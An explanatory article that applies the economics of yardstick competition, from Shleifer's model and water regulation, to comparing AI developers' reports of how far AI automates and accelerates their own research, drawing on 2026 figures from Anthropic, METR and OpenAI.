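# Judging AI developers' automation reports against one another: yardstick competition at the frontier

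## What is yardstick competition, and what is an automation report?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use those models for part of their own research. Governments have reason to ask how much this speeds up the research, because the speedup affects how soon more powerful systems arrive and how closely people can supervise their development. The developer is best placed to know. A regulator sees only what the developer chooses to publish or must hand over, and has nothing to compare a single figure with. If a developer reports that AI has doubled the speed of its research, the figure may be accurate, but it may also be an optimistic estimate of a 50% increase or a deliberate understatement of a tripling.

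Yardstick competition is a method of regulation in which how a regulator treats a firm depends on the results of comparable firms. The economist Andrei Shleifer set out the standard model in 1985 for regulated monopolies. An automation report is an AI developer's own statement of how far AI automates or speeds up its research. A regulator that applied yardstick competition to AI would judge one developer's report against those of other developers.

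### A water company and its neighbours

Water supply in England and Wales is a familiar example. According to Ofwat, the regulator, most people get their water from the one company licensed for their area, so Ofwat limits what the companies can charge. To set a sensible limit, it needs to know what an efficient company would spend. The company knows far more about this than Ofwat does, and it has a reason to give a high estimate, since higher costs justify higher bills. Checking the company's invoices doesn't solve the problem, because genuine invoices can record wasteful spending.

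The regulator can get around this problem by using the costs of other water companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies in similar areas spend £200, £205 and £210 a year per household, and a fourth claims to need £260. The regulator can allow the fourth company the average of the other three, £205, without deciding whether its claim is honest. The fourth company gains nothing by padding its costs, because the average does not include them, and it keeps whatever it saves by spending less than £205.

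In practice, Ofwat sets each company's funding every five years in a process that the National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025) calls the price review. Ofwat relies on econometric models, which estimate statistically what a company ought to spend. CEPA (2023), a consultancy, reviewed these models for Ofwat and recommended a new selection. According to Northumbrian Water, one of the companies being compared, the 2019 review set the efficiency benchmark above the industry's upper quartile, so matching the average was no longer enough. The choice of model remains open to dispute. When several companies challenged the latest review, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally used a different model from Ofwat's. The CMA's *Base Costs Modelling Working Paper* records that the companies made detailed submissions on that model too.

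The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation*, a reference text for utility regulators, describes yardstick competition as competition between comparable operators in separate markets. Water companies serve different households, but AI developers compete for the same customers. Water companies also have accounts that record their past spending. But Reckon, another consultancy, points out that comparisons in the water industry have generally used either historical data or the companies' own forecasts, and that both make price limits depend on somebody's assumptions about the future. An automation report is more like a forecast than a set of accounts because of what it tries to measure.

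### Automation and acceleration

Research automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A developer can automate any of these to varying degrees. Research acceleration is how much faster a developer makes AI progress because of AI. At 2x, a year's worth of progress takes six months.

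*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, which combines the two ideas in one term. Judging reports requires separating them, because the two numbers can differ greatly.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains how. Speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a task takes up a share *p* of the total time, AI makes that task *s* times faster, and nothing else changes, then the whole process runs faster by a factor of

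1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose writing code takes up 30% of the time in a hypothetical research project. AI that writes code ten times faster speeds up the project by 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37 times. Even if the code appeared instantly, the speedup would be only 1.43 times. If people must check all the extra code, and checking grows from 10% of the original time to 20%, the speedup from the tenfold faster AI drops to about 1.2 times. In this example, AI could be writing nearly every line of code while the research runs only about a fifth faster.

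According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and human review of that code had become a new bottleneck. In August, the company estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

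Experts disagree about how long such bottlenecks will last. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop expected AI to take over one hard task after another, with each gain in speed bringing the next one closer. Others thought certain tasks would remain beyond AI's abilities, or that researchers would keep discovering new work that only people can do. An automation figure of 80% or 90% is compatible with all these views, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would resolve the disagreement in advance.

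The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation advises regulators to prefer general measures, such as an electricity company's cost per kilowatt hour, over granular ones, such as its line maintenance cost per kilowatt hour, because a granular measure limits how a firm can improve its score. By that reasoning, research acceleration is a better yardstick than the share of code that AI writes. But acceleration is harder to measure. Anyone with access to a codebase can count lines, while measuring acceleration means comparing the research a company did with the research it would have done without AI, which nobody observes.

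### Why governments want to know

Toner and colleagues name two dangers. Faster progress gives people outside the company less time to notice and respond to new capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. And as AI does more of the research, human researchers understand and control less of it. The first danger grows as research accelerates, while the second depends more on how much of the research is automated. AI may do most of a developer's research even if that research is barely faster than before, so a government worried about both dangers needs figures for both acceleration and automation.

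Automation does not necessarily lead to a loss of control. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap" between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI could narrow this gap, because automated researchers leave extensive logs and people who no longer write code have time to supervise. It could also widen the gap if there is too much work to review or if reviewers become less familiar with the systems they are checking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, stressed the second possibility in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. It warned that once AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and errors that slip through may affect the next generation of models. Inc. Russia, which reported the letter, adds that the institute presented its conclusions as conjecture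 and acknowledged that much of the data came from developers' own estimates.

Policy decisions depend on these figures. Chan and colleagues mention whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set the thresholds at which rules apply. A government will set such rules too late if it underestimates acceleration, and may hold up useful work unnecessarily if it overestimates it. The evidence for large effects was still thin in the summer of 2026. In August, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, judged that there was limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI capabilities in general.

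### What a regulator can check

American law does little to close the gap in knowledge. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found that developers have no broad legal duty to disclose alarming new capabilities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but the Institute for Progress notes that neither law requires disclosure specific to automated research. Officials can also learn of a change long after it happened, because developers use their strongest models in-house for months before release and may never release some.

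Even a published report gives an outsider little to test. Anthropic built its index of research automation from Slack messages and other internal documents, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and a reader cannot repeat the exercise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked more closely at an earlier Anthropic report, the risk report of February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement of what its model could do primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's summary had wrongly counted one missing answer as a negative one. An outsider who has the survey can find an error like that, but it is much harder to establish whether the employees judged correctly. METR pointed to its own research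 on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR later got deeper access and spent 11 weeks on an assessment that drew on confidential research, interviews and performance data from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, as Știrile ProTV reported in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR stressed that the 80% was uncertain. Outsiders can therefore examine a single developer's claim, but the examination is slow, depends on access to confidential material, and gives only a rough estimate of what matters most, how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Comparing developers with one another is appealing because it could provide evidence with less work, or help decide which claims to examine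 in depth.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A water company that shades the truth about its costs shades it upwards. With an automation report the direction is uncertain.

Some audiences reward developers for reporting high numbers. Chan and colleagues expect developers whose models do well on tests of AI research to share the results for marketing and recruiting, while those with weak results may not report them. Investors read the same announcements, and a company raising money gains if they believe its research is pulling away from its rivals'. A developer that campaigns for rules on automated research has another reason to report high figures, because they strengthen its case.

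A high number can also hurt a developer with other audiences. Chan and colleagues note that strong results from AI working alone could stir public fears about unemployment or a runaway increase in AI capabilities. Government intervention is a more direct threat. The Institute for Progress proposes risk thresholds for automated research. If these were crossed, officials would consider shifting researchers and computing power away from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked on 30 November 2026 for legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors (his post is reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If a rule takes effect at 2x, a developer at 2.1x has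 an incentive to find a way of measuring that gives 1.9x.

None of this proves that any developer has misreported. Anthropic said it released its September 2026 figures because the public needs more information about the pace of AI development, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It also urged other developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Still, a regulator cannot correct for a bias whose direction it does not know. A developer can create such a bias without stating anything false, by emphasizing the share of code that AI writes when it addresses recruits and a modest acceleration figure when it addresses officials.

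### When the reports agree

Suppose a regulator collects reports from five developers and finds that the reported figures rise and fall together. One explanation is a common shock, a change that moves every developer's true acceleration at once. Anthropic gives the example of a sudden fall in the supply of electricity or computing power, which would slow them all.

Shared measurement error can also make developers' reports move together when the actual level of automation hasn't changed. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate its productivity gain, and it expects that its employees' estimates are somewhat high too. If every developer surveyed its staff the same way, every report would be too high, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were accurate.

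Firms can also coordinate tacitly, aligning their behaviour without communicating or agreeing, because each expects the others to do the same. If research truly runs at 1.8x at all five developers but each reports 1.3x, the average is 1.3x and no developer stands out. A regulator who trusts the comparison would make the same error as one who had read only a single report, and with more confidence.

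The central trade-off of yardstick competition is that using it can weaken the independence that makes it useful. Comparison yields information only if the comparators, the firms whose results the regulator uses to judge another, report independently of one another. But a developer that knows it will be judged against its rivals' figures has a new reason to keep its own figure close to theirs.

No regulator appears to judge automation reports this way, and no one appears to have published a proposal to do so. Current efforts aim to get more information from each developer. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). California followed in November with recommendations, not yet law, that include ongoing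 oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, and the UK's AI Security Institute has promised draft voluntary standards on the transparency of automated research. The nearest thing to a yardstick is a suggestion by Chan and colleagues that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly in the form of industry-wide aggregates. Such an aggregate would give officials an average to compare a developer's figure with, but Chan and colleagues propose it as a way to handle sensitive data and attach no consequence to a developer's distance from the average.

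## How does Shleifer's mechanism work, and what changes when the firms are AI developers?

In the standard model of yardstick competition, a firm gains or loses money according to its distance from the average. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) observed that a franchised monopoly has little incentive to cut its costs, and proposed paying each firm a price that depends on the costs of identical firms.

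### The price rule

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) sets out Shleifer's model with *n* monopolies, each serving a separate market. Demand is the same in every market, so at price *p* each firm's customers buy *Q*(*p*) units. A firm can lower its unit cost *c*, the cost of making one more unit, by spending money on better equipment or methods. Reaching a unit cost of *c* requires spending *R*(*c*), which rises as *c* falls. The regulator observes only each firm's unit cost and how much the firm spent to reach it, and does not know the functions *Q* and *R*.

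The regulator announces two rules in advance. Firm *i*'s price, *p*ᵢ, will be the others' average unit cost, meaning the average over every firm except *i*. The firm will also receive a lump-sum transfer, *T*ᵢ, equal to the others' average spending on cost reduction. Each firm then chooses its own unit cost, *c*ᵢ, and earns a profit of

(*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) × *Q*(*p*ᵢ) − *R*(*c*ᵢ) + *T*ᵢ.

The firm cannot influence *p*ᵢ or *T*ᵢ, because neither contains any of its own figures. If it lowers its unit cost slightly, it saves that amount on each of the *Q*(*p*ᵢ) units it sells, and it pays for the improvement through *R*. It goes on cutting until the last reduction saves exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to *c*ᵢ to zero gives the first-order condition

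−*R*′(*c*ᵢ) = *Q*(*p*ᵢ),

where −*R*′(*c*ᵢ) is the extra spending needed to lower unit cost a little further.

A planner maximizing the total benefit to customers and firms would set the price equal to unit cost and invest until −*R*′(*c*) = *Q*(*c*). When all the firms choose the same cost, the others' average is that cost, so the price equals unit cost and the firm's condition becomes the planner's. Armstrong and Sappington report that this is the only symmetric equilibrium, the only case in which identical firms make the same choice and none would gain by changing it alone. Every firm breaks even, since the price covers its unit cost and the transfer covers its investment.

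*Yardstick competition* (Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard, 2000), a study for the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, describes this as competition against a shadow firm that the regulator builds from the results of all the other firms. The study adds that a regulator that cannot pay transfers can instead set the price at average cost, so that customers pay for the investment.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose each firm sells 4 units whatever the price. Its unit cost is 10 if it spends nothing to reduce it, and reducing it to *c* requires spending (10 − *c*)²/2.

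If the regulator sets each firm's price equal to that firm's own cost, the firm has no financial reason to cut its cost. If it spends 8 to reduce its cost from 10 to 6, its price also falls to 6 and it doesn't recover the 8, so it leaves its cost at 10. Refunding the 8 would only make the firm indifferent between cutting its cost and leaving it alone.

When the price is the other firms' average unit cost, the firm keeps everything it saves. Each reduction of 1 in unit cost saves it 4, while a further small reduction from unit cost *c* requires investment of 10 − *c* per unit of reduction. The two are equal at *c* = 6, where production costs 24 and the investment 8, a total of 32. The total would be 32.5 at a unit cost of 5 or 7, and 40 if the firm made no effort.

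Now suppose the regulator uses the all-firm average, which includes the firm whose price it is setting. A firm that lowers its cost by 1 also lowers its own price by 1/*n*, so it keeps only 1 − 1/*n* of the saving. It stops investing when 10 − *c* = 4 × (1 − 1/*n*), which gives a unit cost of 6.8 with five firms and 8 with two.

| Price based on | Share of a saving the firm keeps | Unit cost chosen | Investment | Total cost |
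|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| All-firm average, two firms | 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 34 |
| All-firm average, five firms | 4/5 | 6.8 | 5.12 | 32.32 |
| Others' average | 1 | 6 | 8 | 32 |

The regulator should therefore leave a firm's own figure out of its yardstick, especially when there are few firms. With thousands of firms, including it causes negligible error. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals according to a national average that includes the hospital being paid, and *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) treats the effect as marginal. With only five AI developers, however, each firm's own figure would make up a fifth of its yardstick if it were included.

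The results of 6.8 and 8 assume that the transfer leaves out the firm's own investment. If the regulator used all-firm averages for both price and transfer, a firm would keep only 1 − 1/*n* of each saving but would also bear only 1 − 1/*n* of the investment, so it would choose 6 again. The two effects cancel only if the regulator can observe the investment and refund part of it. Nobody refunds a developer for the trouble a candid report may cause it, so a regulator of automation reports couldn't count on this.

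Including a firm's own figure in the average also encourages false reports. Harada and Yamauchi (2014), in *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding*, compared the two averages in a model with two firms. They took the all-firm version from Japan, where regulators cap prices using the average operating cost of all firms. In that version a firm does best to report a high cost whatever the other firm does, because half of any exaggeration is added to its own price cap. When the regulator leaves out the firm's own report, the firm's payoff no longer depends on what it reports, and Harada and Yamauchi conclude that it will tell the truth. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the firm then has no reason either to lie to the regulator or to be honest. Its other interests will decide what it reports, and an AI developer has many of them.

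### When the firms differ

Firms are seldom identical, and Shleifer extended the mechanism to firms that differ in ways a regulator can observe. The usual tool is regression, a statistical method for estimating how costs vary with characteristics such as terrain. To set one firm's price, the regulator runs the regression on the other firms and uses the cost it predicts for a firm with the same characteristics as the one being priced.

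In the earlier example, three water companies spend £200, £205 and £210 per household. Suppose that 10%, 20% and 30% of their customers, respectively, live in hilly districts. Spending then rises by £5 per household for every extra ten percentage points. If 70% of the fourth company's customers live in hilly districts, its predicted cost is £230. Its allowance rises from £205 to £230, and £30 of the £260 it asked for remains unexplained. The prediction also assumes that a pattern seen between 10% and 30% continues to 70%. Lawyers for the fourth company's customers might dispute that assumption, even if the company's own lawyers accept it.

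Armstrong and Sappington point out that the regulator needs detailed knowledge of the differences between firms. If it adjusts for them badly, some firms face financial hardship and others collect unearned profits. The characteristics it adjusts for should also be outside the firm's control, or the firm can get a better price by reclassifying its districts.

A handful of developers would provide very little data for a regression. With five developers, each would be compared with the other four. If the regulator adjusts for computing power, number of researchers and the share of work devoted to new models, the equation has four unknowns (one for each characteristic and one for the starting level) and four data points. It will normally fit those points perfectly whatever they are, so it can't distinguish an honest figure from a false one.

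### What the mechanism requires

Canoy and colleagues list four conditions for using yardstick competition. There must be a market failure to correct, the firms must be comparable, they must know things the regulator doesn't, and their output must be verifiable. The regulator in Shleifer's model doesn't need to know any firm's cost function, so Harada and Yamauchi overstate the problem when they object that the model also demands enormous information about cost functions. But the regulator does need each firm's unit cost and its spending on cost reduction, correctly separated, and these are hard to get from a company's accounts. The firms must also choose their costs without colluding.

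The regulator has to keep its promise. Once a firm has invested and cut its costs, the regulator may be tempted to lower the price and pass the gain to customers. Le Lannier (2009) notes in *Contractual Design and Renegotiation* that theoretical models of yardstick competition assume perfect commitment, while in practice regulators and firms sometimes renegotiate.

*A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel 1999) showed that the mechanism doesn't help a regulator that can pay lump sums at no cost and doesn't care how income is distributed. Such a regulator could pay a single firm the full value of its output to customers and let it choose its own price and cost. The firm would gain from every efficient decision, and the regulator wouldn't object to its large profit. Comparing firms becomes useful when the regulator wants efficiency without giving the firm all the gains.

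Sobel also found that yardstick competition may discourage investment that would make efficient operation possible. According to Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (2003), comparison reveals so much about what a firm can afford that a regulator free to set the terms after the firm invests will take the entire gain. A firm that expects this invests less. The ideal outcome requires the regulator to commit to terms before the firms invest. Sobel concluded that limiting the regulator's information may even be best.

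Dalen (1998), in *Yardstick Competition and Investment Incentives*, had reached a more favourable result for investment that benefits only the firm making it. Yardstick competition can strengthen the incentive for such investment, even without commitment, compared with regulating each firm separately. It is less favourable to investment that also helps other firms. Armstrong and Sappington explain that if a firm's spending reduces its neighbours' costs, those lower costs reduce the price the firm may charge.

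### Claims in place of accounts

None of these economists was writing about AI developers. The implications of their models for automation reports are inferences that no trial has tested.

In Shleifer's model, a firm's profit depends on the gap between the other firms' average cost and its own true cost. If its accounts are sound, the firm can't widen that gap by describing its costs differently. An AI developer, however, decides both how to run its research and what to report about it, and a regulator comparing reports sees only what the developer has written.

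Suppose a regulator puts pressure on each developer in proportion to the square of the gap between its reported figure and the others' average. Misreporting is also risky, because employees may object or an auditor may notice, and suppose this risk grows with the square of the misstatement. If the pressure and the risk carry equal weight, a developer with a true acceleration of 2.4x whose rivals average 1.6x does best to report 2.0x. If the regulator triples the pressure, the best report falls to 1.8x. The pressure therefore makes developers with unusual true figures harder to identify, even though the average already excludes the developer's own figure.

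Economists have also designed yardsticks for reports, and Armstrong and Sappington describe one that relies on similar firms tending to have similar costs. Suppose a firm's costs are either high or low, and a low-cost firm could gain 6 by claiming that they are high. If two firms' costs match four times out of five, the regulator can pay a firm that claims high costs a bonus of 2 when the other firm makes the same claim, and charge it a penalty of 8 when the other reports low costs. An honest high-cost firm breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8. A low-cost firm that lies loses 6 on average, which cancels its gain, and raising the bonus and penalty slightly in the same proportion would make lying a net loss.

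If the costs match only 55% of the time, the bonus has to be 27 and the penalty 33. Armstrong and Sappington warn that penalties this large may be impractical if firms dislike risk or there are limits on what they can be made to pay. They also note that both firms may do well by exaggerating together.

Developers have a further reason to hide good results. A firm that reveals low costs this year faces tougher terms next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that a regulator can overcome this with a single test at the start, provided the penalty outweighs everything the firm would gain in later years from lying. The penalty would have to be large for a developer that expects a high acceleration figure to bring years of restrictions on its research. The regulator would also need to know how closely the developers' true accelerations are related and whether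 a dishonest developer would report too high or too low, and at present it knows neither.

### Rivals in the same market

Because developers, unlike water companies, compete with one another, each can gain from a rule that bears harder on the rest.

A developer judged against the others' average can't move its own yardstick, but it can still move everyone else's. Suppose the regulator orders a detailed audit of any developer whose reported acceleration exceeds the others' average by more than 0.3x. With five developers, one that underreports its acceleration by 0.4x lowers each rival's yardstick by 0.1x. This may trigger an audit of a rival, and the false report also makes the dishonest developer less likely to be audited.

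Yardstick competition can still be worthwhile among rivals. Tangerås models hospitals that compete for patients and finds that the regulator should encourage the more productive hospital to spend more on quality, so that more patients go there. But he also finds that a hospital might misstate its productivity to commit itself to heavy spending on quality and scare its competitor into giving up part of the market. In the model, the regulator prevents this by changing how much each hospital's payment depends on its quality rating. An AI developer might report a startling acceleration figure in the hope of a similar effect, and a regulator with no payments to adjust would have a harder time removing the temptation.

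### No agreed direction and no price

Customers benefit when it costs less to supply the same water. In Shleifer's model, cost-cutting should stop when further investment would cost more than it saves. Research acceleration has no agreed optimum. A government may want faster research for medicine or military advantage and also fear the consequences. Until it decides whether a 2x speedup is better than a 1.5x speedup, its regulator has no basis for rewarding developers on one side of the average and penalising those on the other.

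No regulator sets a price for AI research. In the cost model, a firm keeps every pound it saves, so its reward is always proportional to its result. A regulator of automation reports could instead vary how often developers report or how thoroughly auditors examine them. These instruments are cruder, and they don't include a transfer that guarantees an average firm will break even. Canoy and colleagues say that when a regulator can neither dismiss a public agency's managers nor pay them according to results, it can do little more than publish the comparison. Publishing a comparison of AI developers could encourage them to overstate their automation as easily as to understate it.

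Commitment is also harder for a government overseeing AI developers. A water regulator can promise to let a company keep last year's savings, but a government that learns from a candid report that research has sped up fivefold can hardly promise to ignore it, and probably shouldn't. A developer that foresees this has less reason to measure its acceleration carefully, because the government may use the result to restrict it. This is Sobel's investment problem applied to the information the regulator wants.

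### What should the regulator benchmark?

Acceleration is the figure governments most want to know, but it is the worst one to reward. If an above-average figure brought prestige or lighter rules, each developer would have a reason to automate faster than its rivals, including in work that people ought to check. As they all sped up, the average would rise and the pressure would continue. If an above-average figure brought restrictions instead, developers could understate it, move automated work to a contractor the definition doesn't cover, or actually slow down. A government may want them to slow down, but it would need a fixed limit rather than a comparison, because five developers that all went from 1.5x to 3x would still be exactly average.

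A regulator could instead compare how well developers measure their acceleration. It might ask whether an auditor with the same data arrives at the same figure, whether the report gives a range, and how often later evidence falls within that range. Faults like the ones METR found in Anthropic's risk report would count against a developer. Better evidence is desirable whatever it shows, so a developer with a well-supported estimate of 3x would score as well as one with a well-supported estimate of 1.2x. The comparison itself would therefore give neither developer a reason to race or to conceal its acceleration.

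Developers could still refine their methods while neglecting substance, for example by measuring something trivial very precisely. A developer that invested in a good method and published it would also help its rivals, which would raise the standard it had to meet itself. Armstrong and Sappington describe this spillover problem, and the regulator would need to give credit for sharing to offset it. If every developer copied the highest-scoring method, they would all copy its errors too.

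The other candidate is human oversight, meaning how well people check the research that AI does. Most governments would want more of it, but much of what matters is hard to measure. Tangerås discusses the same problem in hospitals. In 1983 the American government began paying hospitals a flat rate for each Medicare admission, based on average costs, and critics feared that doctors would save money by discharging patients too early. Tangerås cites a general result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that people with several tasks put too much effort into the ones that pay best, so strong rewards can do harm when another important task is hard to measure.

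It would be a mistake to reward developers for the share of AI-written code changes that a person approves, because that share doesn't measure how carefully each change was reviewed. A reviewer who approves 20 changes in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, while one who approves 200 has less than two and a half minutes. Either way, the developer can report that people approved every change. It would be better for auditors to plant faults in the code and count how many the reviewers catch. The regulator would still need to set a fixed minimum, because if oversight deteriorated at every developer, the average would fall too.

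In Tangerås's own model, the best yardstick scheme raises both efficiency and quality, which is a better result than the critics feared. Comparing firms reduces what the regulator must pay them to reveal their productivity, and the regulator can put the savings towards both goals. However, his regulator has some evidence of quality and can pay firms for it. For practical use, he suggests a bonus for hospitals whose costs are below the others' average, paid at a higher rate to those with a good quality rating.

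A regulator of AI developers could combine measures in a similar way. It could audit a developer less often, but only if the developer's measurement was better than the others' average and its reviewers had caught a required share of planted faults. The developer would still report its acceleration but would get no reward for being above or below the average. Tangerås thought the greatest obstacle to his scheme would be finding good objective measures of quality and good cost data. For AI research, the auditors would have to plant faults as subtle as those AI systems produce on their own.

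## What do AI developers report about automation, and can the figures be compared?

A regulator can compare automation reports only if they measure the same thing. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures about their own research, and Google gave a figure for its code. Each company chose what to count and how.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's June post, the source of the 80% figure for AI-written code, also reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The share of code that AI writes depends on what counts as code. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are counted alongside production code.

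In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. One sceptical response, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, argues that an estimate should account for low-value tasks that people would have skipped without AI. Anthropic asked only about projects the employees would have worked on anyway, which removes part of the problem.

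The wording of such questions can change the answer a lot. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the effects were as large as respondents said. A developer that asks its staff about speed will probably publish a higher number than one that asks about value, even if AI helps both equally.

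Anthropic also tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Results would be easy to compare if other developers ran the same test, but the test covers one well-defined task and is weak evidence of how fast a whole company's research moves.

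In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at level 3 ("collaborates") or above in more than 90% of the work, and at level 5 in none of it. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company believes that any leading developer could produce the same index from its own data and have outsiders validate the result.

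Anthropic has also counted the hours worked by its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. In March 2026 the agents together worked more hours than its employees for the first time. By August the agents that individual employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

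### Has Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

None of those figures measures research acceleration. Anthropic addresses acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that tie its safety precautions to what its models can do. The version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold with two conditions, summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI, not from more computing power or other inputs.

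The estimates rose towards 2x during the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites at least 1.5x in the system card (technical document) that Anthropic issued with Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9x in METR's assessment of 5 November.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Then, in a system card dated 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met it, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

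Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, read the findings as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the 2x threshold. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

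A regulator that asked every developer whether it had passed 2x could therefore get a yes from a developer making a forecast and a no from one describing its latest model, even if their research was moving equally fast.

METR's 1.9x is better supported than a staff poll, but it is still a rough estimate. It is how much faster Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5x to 2.8x. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023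 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

A rival's score on a similar index would not be enough for a direct comparison. *Epoch AI*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that Anthropic added its own tests to Epoch's index and that few links connect the internal and external data. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with the ones Epoch publishes.

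The 1.9x also includes progress that AI did not cause. On the simplest reading of METR's estimate, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so the research acceleration is about 1.7x. A developer that reported its total speedup would look faster than one that reported only the part due to AI.

Other developers cannot easily copy METR's method, because the public version leaves out much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's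 own analysis.

### OpenAI, Google and the others

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours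 involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the success rate across all tasks could be quite different.

OpenAI gave no overall figure for how many times faster its research has become, and it expects progress to lag behind its measures of activity because of bottlenecks. Those measures can also rise for reasons other than AI. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, for example, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

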